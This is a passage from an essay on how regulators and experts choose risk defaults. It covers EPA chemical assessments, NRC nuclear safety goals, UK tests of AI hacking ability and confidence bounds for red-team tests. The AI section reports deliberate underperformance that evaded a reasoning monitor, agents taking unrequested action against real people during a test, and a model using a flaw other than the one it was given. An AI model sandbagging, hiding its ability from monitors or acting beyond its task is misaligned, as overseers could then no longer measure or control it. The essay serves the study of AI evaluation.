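When no default covers a harm, the analysis often counts that harm as zero, which complicates the charge of excessive caution. In one of Nichols and Zeckhauser's own cases, EPA estimated the benefits of removing lead from petrol but counted the heart disease prevented only among white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. That analysis was much less cautious than the one for benzene, in which EPA extended results from working-age men to the whole population. Together, the defaults can be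 too strict for one chemical and too lenient for another.

The 1994 committee could not agree on how cautious defaults should be. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (Finkel, 1994) presented the view of members who wanted every default to be scientifically plausible and to lean towards protecting health. An opposing appendix to the National Academies report called debate over which cautious assumption to use "a poor substitute" for research that would make such assumptions less necessary. More research would help both sides, but regulators would still have to decide what to assume in the meantime. The members had read the same evidence, so their disagreement was probably partly about values.

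The wider profession was also divided. In *Default and Inference Options*, Wilson (1998) described one camp that wanted policy to set protective defaults, which only substantial evidence could displace, and another that wanted scientists to choose defaults by consensus. Officials who answer to voters could decide how cautious to be under the first approach, while the second would leave that value judgement to the profession and make it harder for outsiders to see.

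The National Academies' *Science and Decisions* (2009) described decision-making based on risk assessment as bogged down, and assessments of formaldehyde and other chemicals had dragged on. The report recommended that agencies first identify the possible regulations, then design an assessment to help them choose. It also recommended a unified approach to estimating how harm depends on dose, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* reported when the findings came out in 2008. Under the older practice, cancer assessments produced a probability, while most others produced only a reference dose. If a common method produced a probability for both, officials could see how much risk remains after the tenfold factors are applied.

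### Formaldehyde in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers use formaldehyde in wood products, plastics and glues. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA must decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk". According to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety*, EPA concluded in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, that formaldehyde presents such a risk. It relied on an assessment from its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which publishes toxicity values for chemicals. IRIS had issued its first draft on formaldehyde in 2010 and used a cancer model without a threshold, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Formaldehyde Breaks Free from the Shackles of IRIS*, which welcomed the later change.

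In December 2025, under the Trump administration, EPA proposed to replace that model with a threshold of 0.3 parts per million in air. According to ALL4's *U.S. EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Draft Formaldehyde Risk Calculation Memorandum*, EPA now treats formaldehyde as harmful where it enters the body, and only above a threshold. EPA reasons that irritation occurs at lower concentrations than other effects, so a limit low enough to prevent it should also prevent cancer.

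EPA also set the factor for differences among people at 1, according to PolicyRisk's *Toxic Update Alert*. The usual factor of 10 would have lowered the limit to 0.03 parts per million. A factor of 1 is reasonable if the studies covered the most sensitive people, or if people differ little in what irritates them. Otherwise, sensitive people lose their margin of protection.

The two changes affect which uses of formaldehyde count as dangerous. AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that EPA no longer expected some uses to present an unreasonable risk to workers. But EPA's *Revised Draft Unreasonable Risk Determination for Formaldehyde* (2025) still finds an unreasonable risk from short-term inhalation and skin contact.

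Supporters and critics both appealed to science. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, praised EPA for taking account of its scientific advisers' recommendations. Researchers at PRHE, a programme on reproductive health and the environment at the University of California, San Francisco, objected that EPA was assuming zero cancer risk below a certain level, for the first time under the amended Act, and said this would severely underestimate the danger. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review called the draft a "sea-change" from EPA's practice of effectively defaulting to IRIS values. Public comment closed on 2 February 2026, and the National Law Review reported that spring that EPA was still considering the draft.

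It is hard to tell how much of this change reflects evidence and how much reflects a greater tolerance for risk. EPA's advisory committee on chemicals had criticised the agency's approach before the new administration took office, so the proposal did not begin with the change of government. But removing the margin for sensitive people and assuming a threshold for cancer both make the limit more lenient. The legal standard of unreasonable risk stayed the same.

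### The effect of publishing the defaults

Because EPA published its assumptions, critics of the formaldehyde draft could see what it had changed and object before it became final. If the agency's toxicologists had made the same two choices in an unpublished calculation, outsiders would have seen only a new limit. Publication also makes it easier for politicians to intervene. Congress was able to add a tenfold factor for children in 1996 partly because toxicologists already had a familiar list of such factors.

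Writing down a default does not settle who may depart from it or on what evidence. The Red Book committee wanted to allow exceptions, with good reason, because a rule that ignored new evidence would soon be wrong about many chemicals. But whoever decides that the evidence justifies an exception then makes much of the value judgement. In the children's law, Congress at least required reliable data before EPA could use a different margin. That limits the agency's discretion more than a general instruction to use the best science would, though four states still disagreed with EPA about what the law required.

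Publishing each assumption also does not reveal their combined effect, which someone has to calculate and publish separately. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, a reader could approve of each of the five doubled factors without realising that, multiplied together, they turn a stated limit of one in a million into one in 32 million.

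## Numerical safety goals for US nuclear power

In August 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, put a number on the risk it would accept. It declared that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks of accidental death and fatal cancer that people nearby already face. Congress never did this for the "reasonable certainty" of safety that it required for pesticides. The NRC's experience since 1986 gives some idea of how much experts still decide after a regulator has stated how much risk it will accept.

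### Who set the limit

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. According to the NRC's own history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, early regulators judged plants safe without directly asking how safe was safe enough or estimating the residual risk they were accepting. They had no method for calculating that risk until 1975.

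After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety drafted trial goals in 1980. The agency held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, published a proposal for comment in 1982, and adopted a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial. The commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, made the final decision, and Congress never voted on the figure of 0.1%. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the NRC had a good deal of goal independence as well as instrument independence.

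The commissioners adopted two goals in words. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical health objectives support these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
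- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Industry guidance for new reactors translates these into 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per plant-year.

Others had proposed looser limits. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on each person's annual risk of death, about the level of risk that people accept in routine living. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed 1 in 100,000. The Commission's two objectives add up to about 1 in 400,000, so the loosest limit is about 40 times the strictest. The effect of instrument choices can be judged against this range.

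The distance in the cancer objective was a choice of this kind. The 1983 version averaged the risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the final version used ten miles because most of the significant exposure would occur there. If people were spread evenly around a plant and all the harm fell within ten miles, averaging over 50 miles instead of ten would make the plant look 25 times safer against the same 0.1% limit.

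### From deaths to damaged reactor cores

A plant's effect on death rates depends on the wind, the local population and the speed of evacuation as well as on the reactor. NRC staff therefore rely on two surrogate limits for events at the plant itself. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats for lack of cooling, should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should occur less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

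Analysts estimate these frequencies by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would then have to fail, multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the paths. In an invented example, a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50, and the crew has an even chance of restoring power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, this path leads to core damage once in 100,000 years. If one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both, the frequency is nearly six times as high. Analysts of real plants must make similar assumptions about independence.

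The limit on core damage predates the health objectives and was not originally derived from them. The advisory committee proposed it in 1980, doubting that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. The Atomic Industrial Forum arrived at the same number by reasoning that the country should not have an accident as serious as Three Mile Island more than about once in several decades.

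For releases, the commissioners proposed in 1986 that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but they did not define the term. In 1990 they believed this guideline was at most ten times stricter than the health objectives. Staff then tested possible definitions on a representative site and reported in 1993 that any of them would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives. The Commission let them stop looking for a definition. In 1997 the staff proposed the present limit of one large early release in 100,000 reactor-years. They had derived this figure from existing risk studies as the frequency needed to meet the objective for prompt deaths.

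A plant exactly at this limit meets that objective only if a large early release has at most a 1 in 20 chance of killing an average person within a mile. More recent estimates of that chance are far lower. EPRI cites 1.5 in a million for the most serious releases expected at one American plant. On that estimate, a plant at the release limit would be more than 30,000 times safer than the health objective requires. The estimate depends on assumptions about evacuation and how much radioactive material escapes, but even if it were too low by a factor of 100, the release limit would still be much stricter than the health objective. This leakage towards strictness is much larger than the factor of 40 between the competing proposals.

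### The mean and the 95th percentile

A risk assessment produces a range of possible frequencies, because analysts are unsure of the failure rates that go into it. They often describe the range with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. The median and the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median, define the distribution.

Take a plant whose estimated core-damage frequency has a median of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or 3 in 100,000, and an error factor of 10. The 95th percentile is 3 × 10⁻⁴. To find the mean, an analyst first calculates the spread of the distribution:

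σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

mean = median × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.66 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁵

The mean is well above the median because the few very high values pull it up. If the limit is 10⁻⁴, the plant passes on the mean, but its 95th percentile is three times the limit. There is about a 20% chance that its true frequency is over the limit, and a regulator who uses the mean accepts that chance. Using the 95th percentile instead would lower the accepted chance to 5%, but the owner would have to make the plant about three times safer to pass.

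The Commission chose to use the mean when applying its health objectives, and its staff also use mean core-damage frequencies. Its advisory committee had favoured expected values in 1980 because they average over all the possibilities and so reflect some of the uncertainty. The mean also suits an agency that oversees about 100 reactors and wants to limit the total number of accidents. If each reactor has a mean core-damage frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year, the agency should expect 0.8 core-damage accidents per century, however wide the range around that mean. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted chemical regulators to use the same statistic.

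Even when the mean is used, the result still depends on how sure the analysts are. With the same median and an error factor of 13, the mean would be just over 10⁻⁴ and the plant would fail. Overconfident analysts can therefore pass a plant that more cautious ones would fail, even if both groups have the same best guess.

The Atomic Industrial Forum had pointed out that its proposed limits were meant for mean values and that more conservative estimates would need higher limits. In the example, applying the same limit to the 95th percentile instead of the mean makes the rule nearly four times stricter. The commissioners made this choice themselves and published it with the goals. They also wrote that using a mean does not remove the need to understand its uncertainties, and that engineering arguments should support the probabilities.

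### Hazards left out of the model

A hazard that analysts leave out adds nothing to the mean or to the error factor. Suppose the model of the plant above covers only equipment failures and operator mistakes. If earthquakes would add another 5 × 10⁻⁵, including them raises the mean to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is over the limit. A flood that comes once in 1,000 years and always destroys the core would by itself put the plant at ten times the limit.

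The commissioners knew about some of the gaps. They excluded sabotage from the 1983 goals because they saw no basis for measuring the risk. Under NRC guidelines, staff should count external events such as earthquakes where they have the information, and add qualitative judgement because the uncertainties are large. In 1987 the advisory committee asked for a separate objective on how well a plant is run, because the available methods dealt mainly with its design. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital but thought it could not be quantified in a similar way. NRC (1998), a staff paper, noted that annual averages can also hide short periods of much higher risk during temporary plant states.

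Several of these gaps mattered at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, a tsunami flooded its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the operator, the regulators and the government, a cause that calculations of generator failure rates leave out.

Limits per reactor also do not distinguish separate accidents from simultaneous ones. If three reactors at a site each have a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year and fail independently, the chance that all three suffer core damage in a given year is 1 in a trillion. If every failure has a common cause that damages all three cores, the chance is 1 in 10,000, even though the frequency for each reactor is the same.

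The NRC had not licensed the Fukushima plant, so the accident there did not directly test the American limits. The global record is also inconclusive. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so if all of them had been exactly at the core-damage limit, about two accidents would have been expected. Three major accidents have occurred, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the chance of at least that many would have been about one in three. Counting the Fukushima reactors separately gives five, and the chance of at least five independent failures would have been about one in 20. A regulator could therefore be wrong about the frequency of core damage by a factor of two or three for decades without knowing.

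The accident also exposed a gap in the goal. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people at Fukushima, but radiation caused no prompt deaths among the public, so the accident would barely count against the first health objective. NRC staff had already raised the problem of contaminated land after Chernobyl. In 2012 they offered the commissioners several options, including work towards a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. The commissioners, who are political appointees, chose only to update the cost-benefit guidance. They openly made a value judgement about which harms count, holding that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as the protection of health and safety.

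### The case for a public number

When the advisory committee first recommended numerical safety goals in 1979, it expected engineering judgement to remain the main or only basis for many decisions, and wanted the goals as yardsticks for that judgement. In 1987 it listed the weaknesses of risk assessment, including poor data and unavoidable omissions, but still thought the goals would help staff and industry make more consistent decisions.

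The large-release guideline is good evidence for this view. Staff found it far too strict for its purpose by comparing it with the health objectives. Without a stated goal, one in a million might have become the working limit, and nobody could have shown that it differed from what the commissioners intended.

The goals also affect decisions about existing plants. The NRC can order a safety improvement beyond what adequate protection requires only if it would substantially increase protection and justify its cost. Staff treat a cut in core-damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per year as clearly substantial. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001) wrote that the goals influenced regulation mainly through the guidelines for such decisions, although the policy was not itself a regulation.

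The goals only partly constrain regulatory decisions. During the two-year trial, NRC staff found past decisions generally consistent with the goals, but the result depended on how they applied the goals and treated uncertainty. NRC (1994) reviewed the staff's risk assessments after the advisory committee complained that they were used inconsistently. In 1990 the commissioners decided that the uncertainties were too large to make the numerical objectives a condition of a licence, so a plant whose estimated risk is above the goal can still satisfy the law.

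### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The policy statement had not changed since 1986 when the NRC published its history in August 2025, but the rules around it were changing. While drafting Part 53, a new licensing framework for advanced reactors, the agency considered making the health objectives binding. An NRC official who removed the provision argued that the goals apply to reactors in general, not to particular plants. According to Utility Dive, some in the industry also thought binding objectives would restrict how applicants could demonstrate safety.

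The NRC's final rule, issued in March 2026, keeps a numerical dose limit for certain design accidents, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear: What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* reports that applicants propose their own measures and performance objectives for overall risk. Applicants' risk assessments are also expected to cover external hazards and failures that affect several reactor modules, which would fill two of the gaps that mattered at Fukushima.

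Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, had wanted the overall measure to show that new plants would be as safe as existing ones that meet the safety goals. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, which is also favourable to nuclear power, criticises the final rule for referring to the health objectives without making them law and for never clearly defining "safe enough". Applicants may now have more influence over the standard the NRC uses to judge them, although the agency still decides whether to grant a licence.

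A 2025 executive order also told the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole, and criticised the scientific model behind its radiation limits. That model, like the default for carcinogens, assumes that even a small dose adds some cancer risk. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reported in July that the agency planned to keep the model but drop the requirement that plants hold radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". If the NRC had instead assumed that doses below some threshold are safe, plants could have released more radiation and still met the 0.1% objective.

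## How hard evaluators try: UK tests of AI cyber capability

A nuclear risk assessment underestimates risk when analysts leave out a hazard. Similarly, a test of an AI model underestimates its capability when weak elicitation misses an ability the model has. Developers compare test results with a capability threshold, so when evaluators put in less effort, more capable models pass the same threshold.

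### Why a test result is a lower bound

A language model by itself only produces text. To test whether it can hack, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. They may also give it web access, reword its instructions, train it further on similar tasks or let it work longer.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, using three simple techniques. They raised the token budget to between ten and a thousand times the usual level. They had the model summarise its earlier work so that it could continue after filling its memory. On most of the benchmarks, they also let it submit up to 999 answers to the same task. They compare the usual practice, a small budget and a single answer, to testing a human expert "under severe time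 pressure". They chose methods that any evaluator could copy, so techniques tailored to each model might have brought out more capability.

A test result is a lower bound on a model's ability. Breaking into a test network shows that a model can do so under those conditions, but a model that fails might succeed with different tools or a larger budget. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, gives this warning about its tests for dangerous abilities, and adds that longer runs, further training or a different scaffold could reveal greater ability.

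Token budgets are easier to study than most other forms of elicitation. Evaluators can run a model on a large budget, record how many tokens it uses to solve each task, and work out which tasks it would not have solved on a smaller one.

### Larger budgets and longer tasks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities, found that about 8% of hacking tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Small limits had made sense for earlier models, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. The newer models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times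 larger than usual.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore raises success about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens. Because this curve has no natural stopping point, evaluators have to decide when another few percentage points are no longer worth the money, and that depends partly on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous ability.

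A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to test it on tasks of this size. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550. By comparison, the two-year dioxin study on rats cost roughly $3 million.

AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, measured the fewest tokens that any AI agent had needed to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the latter from the research non-profit METR. The number rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In hacking, these include the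 attacks that matter most, because taking over a whole network takes much longer than exploiting a single flaw.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take over The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network. It found that no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to finish in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Its average progress was still increasing when it reached that limit. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that no existing model could take over the network.

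### One model on both sides of a threshold

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon. AISI uses the 80% horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds four times out of five. AISI estimated that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours for the most capable models.

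Suppose a company's safety policy requires extra safeguards for any model with an 80% horizon of eight hours or more on hacking tasks. If an evaluator allows the model 2.5 million tokens and measures a horizon of two hours, the company can release it without the safeguards. If another evaluator allows the same model 50 million tokens and measures 14 hours, the same policy requires the company to add them.

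The larger budget multiplies the horizon by seven, so an eight-hour threshold tested at 2.5 million tokens is about as lenient as a 56-hour threshold tested at 50 million. A regulator who knew this could compensate by lowering the threshold for small-budget tests to a little over one hour. But the multiplier varies between models. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, a factor of six, and AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones. If the threshold and the budget both stay fixed, the policy will become more lenient as models improve, without anyone making a new decision.

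The effect can also be expressed as a delay. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that horizons measured at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, frontier models with a two-hour horizon would need about nine more months to reach eight hours, although the larger test had already put them past the threshold. The delay would be shorter if the latest models' faster progress continued.

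Forecasts also depend on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow about sixfold in a year, whereas with a 60% steeper trend they double about every three months and grow about seventeenfold. A government deciding how soon it needs stronger defences would plan very differently for these two growth rates.

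AISI kept its token limit low, at 2.5 million, so that it could compare models over time, and because without a limit the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate their horizons. It acknowledged that the limit understated what the models could do. The limit works well for tracking a trend, but a company that used the published figure to decide whether to release a model would be relying on a test that was too lenient for that purpose.

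The horizon figures are rough, particularly for long tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. On those six tasks, the budget mattered less than the fitted horizons suggest. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. A policy that required safeguards for any model able to solve most of the long tasks would have covered both models with or without the limit. If the policy applied only to models that solved all six every time, it would have covered GPT-5.5 only without the limit. How evaluators combine results into a single measure of ability is therefore another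 instrument choice, and it can cancel or magnify the effect of the budget.

### Counting refusals as successes

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it harder to test what a model knows. A model that declines to answer a question about making a pathogen may or may not know the answer.

In its biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes. One of these tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's threshold was 80%, a level based on experts' answers. Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes, so the scoring rule determined whether it was over the threshold.

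These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. To reach 80%, Astra would have had to get at least 10 of the 16 refused questions right. If it had guessed at random among the four options, it would have got about four right and scored 70%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the same model on other biology questions, uses a third rule, which leaves out refused questions. On OpenAI's test, that would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. This score assumes that the model would do as well on the questions it refuses as on the ones it answers, which may be wrong, since the most dangerous questions may also be the hardest.

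In the other three tests of this kind, Astra was above the threshold in two and below it in one, whichever of OpenAI's two scores was used. Counting refusals as successes therefore put it above the threshold in three of the four tests instead of two. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat the model as having "High" capability in biology, the level that triggers extra safeguards. That decision would have been easier to argue against if Astra had been above the threshold in only half the tests.

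Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, describes OpenAI's rule as a choice between the risk of crediting a model with an ability it lacks and the risk of missing one it has. She considers the choice defensible, but objects that the system card doesn't distinguish it from a technical one. This is Rudner's argument applied to a marking scheme. OpenAI did publish both scores, so readers who would have chosen differently can at least see how the result changes.

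Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. OpenAI did this in its biology tests for "Critical" capability, its highest level. Outside evaluators depend on the company to provide such a version.

Evaluators can see when a model refuses, but a model that suspects it is being tested might instead give wrong answers on purpose, and evaluators would then learn little even with a very large budget. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. These experiments show that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Even so, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch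 a model that tried.

### Whose resources to match

No evaluator has an unlimited budget, so a reasonable rule would be to give the model whatever a real attacker could give it. McFadyen and colleagues note that high-budget results indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while low-budget results indicate how easily poorer ones could misuse the model. Evaluators must therefore decide which attacker they are worried about before they can apply the rule.

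Almost any criminal could afford $10 a run, so a limit of 2.5 million tokens is hard to defend on this basis. A hostile intelligence service could pay for thousands of runs, build special tools, train the model further if it had stolen a copy, and assign experts to help when the model got stuck. OpenAI went some way towards matching this effort in its own tests of Astra. It gave the model up to 64 subordinate agents and set it to attack a widely used web browser, while human experts supervised but offered no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some security protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release.

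OpenAI's biology thresholds specify whom the model would help. "High" capability means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" includes helping experts develop new ones. Specifying the user makes the value judgement easier to see. A country worried mainly about extortion gangs might reasonably test models with a gang's budget, while one that expected sabotage by a foreign state would need a far larger budget. Legislators could express a view on which attackers to test for without technical knowledge of AI.

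An attacker's aims matter as well as its wealth. AISI reports a measure proposed by Irregular, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, and suggests that evaluators look for the budget that minimizes it. AISI also gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the long run costs $10 and the short run costs proportionately less, at 40 cents, each success costs $8 with short runs and about $33 with long ones. A thief with thousands of possible victims would choose short runs. A saboteur with one target who expected only one chance would pay for a long run, so an evaluator who chose the budget with the lowest cost per success would underestimate the saboteur's chance of success by a factor of six.

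The right budget also changes over time because, as AISI notes, falling prices put larger budgets within more people's reach. If evaluators set the budget at what a criminal can spend on the day of release, they may underestimate what the same criminal could do with the same model a year later.

Giving an AI agent the tools an attacker would have can be dangerous. AISI used to give agents internet access in some hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. These precautions protect bystanders, but an agent with restricted access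 may show less of what it could do for a criminal who imposes no such limits. AISI had to judge how to weigh the harm a test might cause against the harm of missing a dangerous ability.

### Where extra effort adds little or misleads

The British results come mainly from hacking and software tasks, and larger token budgets do not help on every kind of task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack.

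Other research broadly supports this explanation. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a mixture of tasks and found that the gains from longer runs levelled off. Making several attempts also helped little, because the models could not reliably tell which of their answers was right. A hacker has less trouble telling whether an attempt worked, because the attack either gets in or does not. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on a set of offensive hacking tasks but did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although the gains eventually shrank so much that starting again was more efficient than continuing.

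We therefore can't assume that a larger budget would multiply a model's ability in biology by seven. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that time limits, poor handling of the model's memory or too few chances to correct a mistake can each flatten the curve, so a flat curve does not prove that evaluators have reached the limit of what a model can do.

A more serious objection is that great effort in a test can exaggerate the danger outside it. Nobody was defending The Last Ones, the model began with access to the network, and AISI imposed no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. An agent that uses 30 million tokens trying one attack after another might succeed in the simulation, but a real company could have noticed it long before then. For these reasons, AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

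*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues for testing the most an agent can achieve, because this gives early warning of abilities that may soon become common. But it cautions that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of what would happen on a typical attempt, and recommends also reporting success rates for a given level of spending. It adds that test scores can be too high because developers train models on very similar tasks, or because the test questions have leaked into the training data. OpenAI suspected a similar problem when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. In one case Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one that it remembered.

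Outside the laboratory, people can also mistake effort for ability. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations rose to 262% above its 2025 level in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that the programme came with up to $100 million of free use, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much looking for them. Epoch still concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, as distinct from finding them.

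Evaluators underestimate a model when they give it a small budget and overestimate it when they test it on an undefended target. These errors might roughly cancel, but evaluators have no reason to expect that. They can reduce both by using harder targets and larger budgets, as AISI has begun to do. Its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

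Even this test left out some difficulties of a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An evaluator who stopped that run at $10 would have recorded a failure, even though $50 would not deter a serious attacker.

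## Confidence levels: what a test with no failures shows

Suppose evaluators try 300 times to get a model to help with a cyberattack, using tools and a token budget that everyone agrees are generous, and the model refuses every time. Its true failure rate may be zero, but a model that helped once in every 500 attempts on average would also have a better than even chance of refusing all 300. To apply a safety rule that limits the failure rate, someone has to decide how confident they want to be, because that determines how high a rate the result still leaves open.

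### The highest failure rate that fits a clean test

If a model fails in a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 300 attempts, this chance is 22% at a failure rate of 0.5%, and 5% at a rate of 1%. Evaluators choose a small probability, α, and rule out any failure rate that would make a clean result less likely than that. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and solving for p gives the highest rate they cannot rule out:

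upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

A confidence level of 95% means that α is 0.05, and a level of 80% means that it is 0.2. After 300 clean trials, the bounds are:

80% confidence: 1 − 0.2^(1/300) ≈ 0.54%

95% confidence: 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If the legal limit were 0.7%, evaluators would pass this model on its 300 refusals if they required 80% confidence, but fail it if they required 95%.

The confidence level also determines how much testing a company must do. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 161 trials without a failure at 80% confidence and 299 at 95%. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a one in five chance of passing the shorter test and a one in 20 chance of passing the longer one. A legislature that sets the limit at 1% and leaves the confidence level to experts therefore lets them decide how many borderline models pass. The effect of their choice is modest.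 For the same number of trials without a failure, moving from 80% to 95% confidence less than doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, while the competing proposals for nuclear safety goals differed by a factor of 40.

The probability that the true failure rate is below 1% depends on both the test result and how likely the model was to be unsafe before anyone tested it. A 95% bound of 1% therefore does not mean that this probability is 95%, though people easily misread it that way.

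### How much evidence a release needs

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Red-team evaluations are tests in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which fails at some rate p, with an acceptable one that fails half as often. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the unsafe model produces a clean result, divided by the chance that the acceptable one does:

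Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

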